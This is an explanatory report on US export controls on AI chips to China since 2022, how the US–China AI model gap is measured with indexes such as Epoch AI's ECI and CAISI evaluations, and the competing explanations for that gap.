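# What US export controls have done to the US–China AI gap, and how one could tell

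## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what is in dispute?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules and has amended them repeatedly; the rules and amendments are together called "the controls". Over the same period, Chinese AI developers have stayed some months behind the best American models. How much the controls contribute to this lag is disputed, because a richer American industry, or simply the difference between leading and following, could also produce one.

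### What the chips are for

An AI chip does many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what building or running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia designs the chips at the centre of the dispute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Processing power, the number of calculations a chip can do per second, usually limits how fast a developer can train a model. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, warns against such sales and says that once a model is finished and answering questions, the tighter limit is usually memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can fetch the numbers it works on. Chips also differ in interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which they pass data to one another, which matters because developers train leading models on many chips at once.

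Training a large AI model in a practical amount of time takes many chips working together. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, a figure that CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) repeats. That is about 318 years for one chip running continuously, or about two months for 2,000 chips, provided they can exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine. V3 also used relatively little computing power. By June 2025 the American developer xAI had some 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus data centre, by IFP's count.

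Developers use their compute (the processing capacity they own or rent) for three things. They run experiments to test designs and training methods at small scale. They train the model itself, in one or a few very long runs. And they serve users, which engineers call inference. Every answer uses some compute, and an answer that the model works out at length uses more.

The final training run can be a small part of a developer's total computing. At two dollars per chip-hour, DeepSeek's V3 run comes to about $5.6 million. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. A rental bill isn't directly comparable to a purchase price, and the estimate rests partly on anonymous sources, but the servers were clearly used for much more than training V3. A chip shortage therefore does not necessarily lead to a worse model,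 because a developer can protect its main training run by experimenting less or turning customers away.

### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, with refusal as the default. The rule also covered certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which allowed Washington to restrict products from Taiwan. It covered chipmaking equipment too, and the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains that licences to supply Chinese-owned factories producing logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer would also be refused by default.

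Nvidia almost immediately found a legal way around the chip restrictions. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, so Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, slowed its interconnect by blowing fuses already on the chip, and sold it to China as the A800. The H800 was a similarly limited version of the newer H100, with some re-engineering. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that a special version for China would take years to design. The A800 and H800 remained legal to sell to China for about a year, and they performed so similarly to the originals that there was almost no market for large-scale smuggling.

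On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect speed as a test, so processing power alone could put a chip off limits. It also added a limit on performance density to prevent further workarounds. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also announced a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which stopped them from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau only asked for public comments on the renting of chips in foreign data centres.

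With the A800 and H800 now barred from sale to China, Nvidia offered the H20, which had much less processing power but was still useful for serving users. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. The official reason was a risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia booked a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). Later that year the administration announced that it would approve H20 sales, but Chinese regulators then banned the imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips (IFP).

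In December 2025 Washington also decided to allow exports of the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced refusal by default with case-by-case review for the H200 and anything less powerful. One condition is that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. Sales then picked up, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's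 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Beijing had meanwhile restricted the imports.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented compute. It is an interim final rule, issued on 16 November 2026 and published on 19 November. Following an executive order, its text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres, wherever they are, that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of the Bureau's measure of processing performance, according to a law firm's note to clients, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A modest cluster of about 570 chips at the January rule's upper limit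 would reach it. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommender systems of the kind used by shops and social media are exempt. The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that was never enforced.

| Nvidia chip | What it is | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
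| A100 | The company's leading chip when the controls began | Refused by default from October 2022; case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| H100 | First chip of the next generation, Hopper (2022) | As for the A100 |
| A800, H800 | A100 and H100 with a slower interconnect | Legal until November 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper chip with much less processing power | No licence needed until April 2025; limited licensed sales later |
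| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory (2024) | Refused by default until January 2026; case-by-case review since |
| B300 | Flagship of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper | Refused by default |

### From a rule to a gap

Anyone who credits the controls with holding China back, or blames them for failing to, assumes a chain of causes, and any step in it can fail. A rule changes how many chips reach China and how many chips Chinese firms can rent abroad. That supply changes how much compute a particular developer has, which changes how capable its models are. The capability gap is the difference between that developer's best model and the best American model at the time.

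The strictness of US rules does not always match the supply of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could still buy near-frontier chips, the A800 and H800, while a strict rule was in force. In 2026, by contrast, US officials had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld its own approval, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Chinese developers who were short of H200s in the autumn of 2026 were therefore short partly because of Chinese policy, not only US controls.

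Developers within a country also differ in how many chips they have available. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by the middle of 2022, before any of these rules existed, and only four other companies in China had that many. The first rule did not immediately constrain firms with such a stockpile, but newcomers had none to rely on. Large internet companies may need most of their chips to serve their users.

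More compute usually makes for a better model, but methods also matter, and DeepSeek's model reflects both the chip restrictions and the company's ingenuity. Many of its improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect particularly well, which the industry analyst Ben Thompson took as evidence that the company really had trained on H800s.

Finally, the gap can widen because American developers speed up, even if nothing changes in China. The controls might contribute to this. IFP points out that Hopper and Blackwell chips use much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, making fewer chips for China may let Nvidia make more for American customers.

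### What people disagree about

The claim that the controls caused part of the gap compares what happened with what would have happened without them (the counterfactual). Suppose a driver takes a detour around some roadworks and arrives twenty minutes late. Whether the detour made her late depends on how long she would have waited at the roadworks. She can estimate that wait from traffic reports or by asking a colleague who took the other road, but she can't look it up or work it out from the twenty minutes alone. Similarly, the effect of the controls has to be estimated, and can't be worked out from the number of months between American and Chinese models alone.

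People often confuse two questions about the controls' effect. The first is how many months smaller the gap between US and Chinese models would be today without the controls. The second is whether the controls have made the gap grow faster, or close more slowly, than it otherwise would have.

China's lag can shrink even as the controls' effect on it grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lag was twelve months two years ago and is eight months now, and that without the controls it would have been ten months then and five now. A critic could truthfully say that China has been catching up under the controls, but the controls would account for two months of the earlier lag and three months of the present one. With other numbers for the world without controls, the same observed lags would mean that the controls had no effect.

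Both of these questions are about whether the controls slowed China. Whether the controls achieved their aims is a separate question that depends on what the aims were. In the Bureau of Industry and Security rule of October 2022, officials cited Chinese military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, along with intelligence gathering and surveillance. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added that it had also tried to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses AI more directly and is meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

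The lag between the two countries' best models is a fair, if incomplete, measure of progress towards the last of these aims, but a poor one for the aims of 2022. An army that wants to simulate weapons or search surveillance footage may not need a frontier model, and it might get the chips it needs even while commercial developers run short. The timescale also matters. CSIS, which supports the controls, holds that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious commercial interest in the question, complained for years that they would encourage Chinese chipmakers and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Both could be right, since the controls could delay Chinese developers by several months now and still leave the United States facing a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

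## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and how is that measured?

On the broadest measures, the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones for most of 2026. On narrower tests, they ranged from nearly level to far behind. Capability has no natural unit, so anyone measuring the lag must choose which tests to use, how to combine the scores and what counts as having caught up, and each choice can change the estimate by months.

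### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. No single benchmark tracks several years of progress well, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models get nearly full marks on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

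The ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking. Examiners can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the ECI, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

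σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when C equals D. A model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives an example from Anthropic's version of the index: a model at just under 130 should get half of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, right.

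An index that combines benchmark results can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, and nobody has to set the benchmarks' weights by hand. Somebody still has to choose which benchmarks to include, though, and a single score hides the difference between a model that is good at programming and one that is good at mathematics. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the scale, and GPT-5 is at 150.

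Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day, finding the first American model that scored more than one point higher, and counting the time since that American model came out. In data up to December 2025, the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

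### From points to months

DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. The first American model clearly above that was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025. That puts the lag at about seven and a half months, though the calculation is fragile.

The score is an estimate, however, with an uncertainty interval of 141.0 to 147.2. If the true score is 141.0, OpenAI had already passed it with o1 in December 2024, and the lag is over 11 months. If it is 147.2, the first American model ahead is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, and the lag is about five months. But Grok 4 would lead by only 0.2 points, which the one-point rule counts as a tie. The first clearly better model would then be GPT-5 of August 2025, and the lag would be less than four months.

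Scores also change later, because new test results alter the whole fit. In the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 and o3 scores 147.1, so they are about level. The first clearly better model is now o3-pro, from June 2025, so the lag has shrunk to less than six months, although neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor o3 has changed.

A gap in points doesn't convert reliably into months either. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones between January and late May 2026. This roughly compares China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The average gap was 8 points, and the average lag was four months. But the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which 8 points take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which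 are also about 8 points apart, came out eight and a half months apart.

Most of this disagreement comes from how catching up is defined. For this comparison, Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This lenient rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher gives six months. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag the scores allow than to the most likely one.

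The seven-month lag reported with data from 2025 and the four-month lag reported in May 2026 don't show a rapid catch-up, because the two figures use different rules and compare different groups of models. The earlier figure for open and closed models was three months, so on that comparison the lag had grown slightly, from three months to four.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The lag has barely changed on the ECI. By the one-point rule, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) were each 5.7 months behind at release, Qwen3.7-Max (May) 5.3 months and Kimi K3 (July) 4.4 months. The daily lag averaged about six months from December 2025 to August 2026. That is a month less than the earlier average, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of these scores, and the earlier average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4.

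The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports similar or longer lags. It isn't a neutral party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it commits to its tests before seeing the results, and some of those tests are unpublished. Its method resembles the ECI but uses individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the model, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind. GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, had more than ten times its odds of solving a given task.

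On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro is also level with GPT-5, at 149.2 against 150.0. The two evaluators agree about the model, but their estimates of the lag differ by almost two months because they count from different releases. CAISI's eight months go back to the release of GPT-5 itself, while the one-point rule gives only six and a half months because it counts from the first clearly better model, GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025.

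In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model, released in June, to be similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six is partly due to which model CAISI tested in April. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K2.6 scores almost two points higher on the ECI, with a lag of about five months.

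Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, started the loudest argument about whether China had caught up. It ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind two American models each less than six weeks old. On that index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The later official ECI score places Kimi K3 between the same two American models as the preliminary score did, so the longer range still holds.

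The two indexes differ this much because they give weight to different abilities. Kimi K3 is strong at AI agent tasks and short programming problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. But it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly. If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

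Chinese models look weaker in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. However, a large gap in scores can correspond to a short lag in time when the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, even though GLM-5.2 was by then far below the newest American models.

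Many press reports give the gap as a percentage, and these figures show the most narrowing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reported a gap of only 2.7 percentage points on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and many voters probably ask questions that dozens of models can now answer well.

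The gap between two models' test scores also tends to shrink as the scores approach 100%. Suppose an American model scores 80% and a Chinese one 70%, and a year later their successors score 96% and 92%. The gap has fallen from ten points to four, but the Chinese model now makes twice as many mistakes as the American one, up from one and a half times as many.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree on whether Chinese models are catching up. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took its four-month estimate from a Mozilla report. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at a record low of around 3%. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach nine months, which is a warning about the future rather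 than a measurement. The article named the export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese developers.

| Measure | Period | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, China against US (Epoch AI scores) | Dec 2025 – Aug 2026 | About six months | Steady |
| ECI, open against closed (Epoch AI) | Jan – May 2026 | Four months, or 8 points | Slightly wider than in 2023–2025 |
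| CAISI, general capability | Apr – July 2026 | Eight months, then six | Narrowing, partly through choice of model |
| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Narrowing |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May – June 2026 | 9%, then 6% | Narrowing |
| Arena (Stanford) | 2026 | 2.7 percentage points | Single reading |
| Ahmed | Nov 2026 | Up to nine months | Widening, as a forecast |

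### What distorts the figures

Most of the known distortions make the gap look smaller than it is. The simplest is saturation, in which both models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish them. CAISI recorded 100% for GPT-5.5 and 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of competition mathematics problems, but 78% and 44% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

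PortBench also avoids the problem that scores on public benchmarks can rise without the model getting equally better at anything else. This happens when the questions leak into training text or when developers train heavily on similar tasks, and an outsider usually can't tell which occurred. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with about eight months in CAISI's evaluation. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. American developers also tune their models to tests, so tuning makes the gap look smaller only if Chinese developers do it more. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

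Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which results to report. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 were for vision or agentic tasks, and none were for cybersecurity.

An evaluator can also underrate a model by running it badly. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. To guard against such mistakes, CAISI checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's results before it publishes.

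A lag between countries compares the best model from each, so it doesn't measure the distance between a typical American developer and a typical Chinese one. The leading American company changes over time, and the others can be behind the frontier too. On the Artificial Analysis index in July, scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese developers.

Release dates show only roughly when a developer reached a given level, because companies finish models weeks or months before releasing them. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States makes the lag look about a month shorter than it is. The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, and tends to be short on the day of a big Chinese release. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI when it came out. No Chinese model had beaten its score by 1 September, so the lag had grown to almost six months.

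The hardest distortion to correct is that American companies don't always release their strongest models. They may hold one back for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public test results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than releasing it generally. scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161. At the time, the best publicly available American model scored 158.6 and the best Chinese one 150.9. Including Mythos Preview widens the gap from about 8 points to about 10.

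It doesn't change the lag in months, because that lag is counted from the date when American models passed the level Chinese models have now reached, which they did publicly months earlier. A forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach today's American level, is more sensitive to it. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The backward-looking lag on the same trend lines was six months.

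Withholding models could eventually distort the backward-looking lag too. If American companies kept all their new models private for six months, Chinese developers could catch up in every public ranking while remaining as far behind as before.

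## How do supporters and critics of the controls read the same gap?

Supporters and critics of the controls mostly agree that Chinese models lag by some months, and that this lag has held steady on the broadest index and shrunk on others. They disagree about the cause. The compute explanation is that Chinese models lag mainly because the controls limit the chips their developers can use. The capital-and-talent explanation is that the United States has more money, people and strong companies, and would lead even without the controls. The follower explanation is that Chinese developers stay close behind by copying, whatever their supply of chips, but can't close the gap because they have to wait for something to copy. The delay explanation is that the controls matter, but their main effect on models hasn't appeared yet. The adaptation explanation is that Chinese developers responded to the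 chip shortage by learning to save enough compute to make up for it. Many people hold more than one of these views.

### Too few chips

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sets out the full compute explanation in its policy paper *2028* (2026). Anthropic observes that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. Better methods matter too, but developers find them by running experiments, so a shortage of chips also slows that work. Chinese factories can't fill the shortage. By one estimate in the paper, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers have plenty of skilled people, energy and data, so compute is the main thing holding them back. Anthropic concludes that without the controls, China could have built AI as good as America's or better.

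If chips matter this much, a lag of a few months looks surprisingly short. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese developers smuggling chips, renting others abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. In its paper, Anthropic suggests that the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if Washington shut off these routes.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, had already made a similarly strong claim in 2025. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China would be ahead of the United States by now if the controls had never existed. He points out that before they took effect, leading Chinese firms were producing more AI patents than leading American firms, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres.

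These facts give Allen's claim little support. Patents and citations measure research activity, not the ability to build a frontier model, and the near-equal spending dates from before the boom that followed ChatGPT. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the first controls came in. The controls can't have caused a lead that already existed, and China would have had to close that whole gap in less than two and a half years to be ahead by early 2025. But Chinese developers did cut the lag from years to months with the controls in force, so they could conceivably have gone faster without them. Allen words his claim as a possibility, and it is best read that way.

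Lennart Heim also credits the controls with slowing China substantially, but he never expected the slowdown to show up as a long lag. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much total compute. (A chart in the article shows shares of 77% for the United States and 12% for China, which is closer to six times.) He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or make them cheaply. Likewise, a country or developer short of chips can still reserve enough for one important training run, but the country will have fewer companies at the frontier.

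Heim's forecast overestimated China's progress, since the lag on the ECI was still about six months at the end of 2025. His reasoning still holds, though, and it casts doubt on attempts to measure the controls' effect by comparing each country's best model.

### More money, with or without the controls

People who attribute the gap to capital and talent agree that compute matters, but dispute why China has less of it. Frontier models are extremely expensive. American companies earn more from AI and can raise more from investors, and would have had these advantages under any export rules. They would therefore have bought more chips than their Chinese rivals even if Nvidia had been free to sell to everyone, and China would still have lagged to some extent.

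People concede this argument more often than they advocate it. Anthropic credits the controls, but it also writes of America's "colossal capital advantage" and says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that China would have reached parity without the controls, because a developer that can't afford the chips gains little from being allowed to buy them.

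The best-known evidence on the other side is a July 2024 interview in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been a problem for the company but the bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek has a wealthy hedge fund behind it, though, so its experience may not be typical. Money and chips are also hard to separate, because investors have little reason to pay for a data centre if its owner can't legally fill it with advanced chips. Part of today's difference in spending could therefore be a result of the controls.

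In this explanation, talent matters less than money. Anthropic calls the researchers in Chinese labs world-class, and Allen notes that DeepSeek's technical team seems to have trained almost entirely in China.

### Copying is quicker than inventing

Allen also raises the follower explanation, as a threat to American companies. The largest drug companies spend about $2.4 billion and 10 to 15 years on a typical new medicine, which a generic manufacturer can then copy for a tiny fraction of that. Patents delay the copying, but Allen doubts that any court could protect American AI companies from Chinese imitators in the same way.

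If AI works like this, the leader pays to find out what is possible, including for the experiments that fail. Once it releases a model, its rivals know it can be done. They can study whatever the leader has published and train their own models on the new model's answers. They match it a few months later after spending much less, but they stay behind because they can't copy a model before they have seen it. The lag would be about the same with or without the controls.

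The historian Chris Miller comes close to this view in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He calls Chinese developers fast followers "at worst" and concludes that the chip controls have not seriously slowed improvements in their models. He also mentions press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, which would count against a shortage. But many of those chips may belong to badly run data centres owned by state firms, which doesn't help a developer like DeepSeek.

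Miller is much more impressed by what restrictions have done to Chinese chipmaking. In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from buying a machine for making the most advanced chips. Miller thinks SMIC could otherwise have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The sale was blocked three years before the controls of October 2022, so those controls don't account for all of the success he describes.

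Miller also reaches his two verdicts in different ways. For chipmaking, he asks how far China would have got without the restrictions. For models, he concludes that the controls did little, mostly because the two countries have had close benchmark scores over three years. But he can't tell from those scores how good Chinese models would have been with more chips.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, senior fellow Chris McGuire says that training on another model's outputs replaces only part of the work, and that Chinese developers still need American chips for the rest. If he is right, a developer that copies but has too few chips would eventually fall further behind.

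### The effect is still to come

Allen and Heim both combine the compute explanation with the delay explanation. Allen sees DeepSeek's success as largely a delayed effect of the A800 and H800 loophole in the 2022 rule. Developers could keep using those chips long after sales stopped.

Meanwhile, the computing power needed at the frontier keeps growing. Heim notes that AI training has gone from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. A country that can just about assemble a competitive cluster now may not manage one ten times as large. Heim estimates that a Chinese developer using domestic chips might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that it would also use more electricity and face harder engineering problems. He expects that the controls "may eventually bite harder", and Allen thinks their greatest effects are still well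 ahead.

This argument is weak because "eventually" sets no date by which the effect should appear, so any number of years without one can be explained away. Miller was more sceptical about models but did give a timeframe. In July 2025 he allowed that the difference in chip access might grow over the next year or two and let American companies train significantly better models. Fourteen months later, the lag on the ECI was still about six months.

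Allen and Heim could fairly reply that the restrictions had hardly begun to take effect, given the continued H20 sales, smuggling and rented chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, presents a strict-enforcement scenario in which the compute installed in the United States rises from six times to 12 times what Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad, in 2027. If the lag stayed at six months long after such a change, that would be hard to reconcile with the delay explanation.

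### Scarcity as a spur

The adaptation explanation became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress instead of impeding it. Engineers with few chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently, and they may find methods that better-supplied rivals would never have looked for. The article made its argument conditional on the accuracy of DeepSeek's cost figures, which cover only the final training run.

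Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of such a response. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they counted how often users copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also published more papers on saving compute, relative to American researchers.

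Both measures are rough. The team inferred users' countries from the time of day, so it couldn't distinguish Chinese programmers from others awake at the same hours. For papers, it tracked the difference between Chinese and American totals, which would also grow if Chinese researchers were publishing more on every topic. The team claims only an association, and neither measure shows whether Chinese models got better.

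Allen accepts that scarcity pushed DeepSeek towards certain kinds of efficiency, but he rejects the idea that China benefited. He argues that American developers were also looking for savings, because savings are worth a lot of money, and that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. He adds that an equally ingenious company with more chips would have got further.

According to CSIS, Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same result because of their restricted chips. For adaptation to offset this, scarcity would have to make their methods two to four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Epoch AI has estimated that methods across the industry become about three times as efficient each year, so Chinese developers would have to be roughly eight to 15 months ahead of where they would have been on that trend, even without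 counting the chips they couldn't get at all. They would also have to keep the new methods to themselves, but DeepSeek publishes nearly all of its methods, and American companies can apply them to much larger clusters.

Nvidia's version of the argument is about chips more than models. According to Rhodium Group's summary of his position, Jensen Huang complained that the controls encourage Chinese chipmakers and argued that tighter ones would waste a chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. It is unclear whether Nvidia will keep making this argument without him. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026) reports that the company put its trade compliance team under a new committee within days of his resignation on 12 November.

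Supporters, including the Washington think tank FDD (2025), reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and Anthropic cites the Made in China 2025 programme. The controls therefore didn't start the drive, but they could have sped it up. Domestic chips had not replaced the imports by 2025. Miller cites an official American estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. Self-reliance may matter a great deal later, but it does little to explain why the lag has been so short.

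### Explanations that fit any outcome

All five explanations can accommodate a lag that moves in any direction.

| Explanation | If the lag narrows | If it holds steady | If it widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More chips are reaching Chinese developers | Smuggling and rental are keeping pace with American growth | The controls are holding |
| Capital and talent | Chinese developers have found more money | Spending is growing at similar rates | American companies are pulling away in spending |
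| Follower | Copying has become easier | Developers copy each new model at the usual speed | American companies are guarding their models better |
| Delay | Old stocks and loopholes still dominate | The effect hasn't arrived | The effect has arrived |
| Adaptation | Scarcity has produced better methods | Better methods roughly replace the missing chips | The easy savings have run out |

These explanations can still be tested by checking whether more chips had reached China or whether spending had diverged. But it is a problem if people switch explanations to fit the result.

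Supporters of the controls tend to read a widening gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrowing one as evidence that they need tightening. On that reading, no gap could count against the controls. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company saw Chinese rivals closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation and wanted tighter controls. McGuire thinks China is holding steady at six to eight months behind by "exploiting every avenue available". Ahmed, who warned of a wider lag, named the controls as one cause.

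Blaming evasion can still be legitimate if there is separate evidence of it. According to McGuire, the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Kimi K3 shows what a Chinese developer can do with such chips, and it would be wrong to cite the model as proof that chips don't matter or as a success for the controls. Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead in 2028 could at least be proven wrong. But enforcement is never perfect, and the paper doesn't specify how much smuggling and copying the forecast allows for, so it would be easy to blame a disappointing lead on either.

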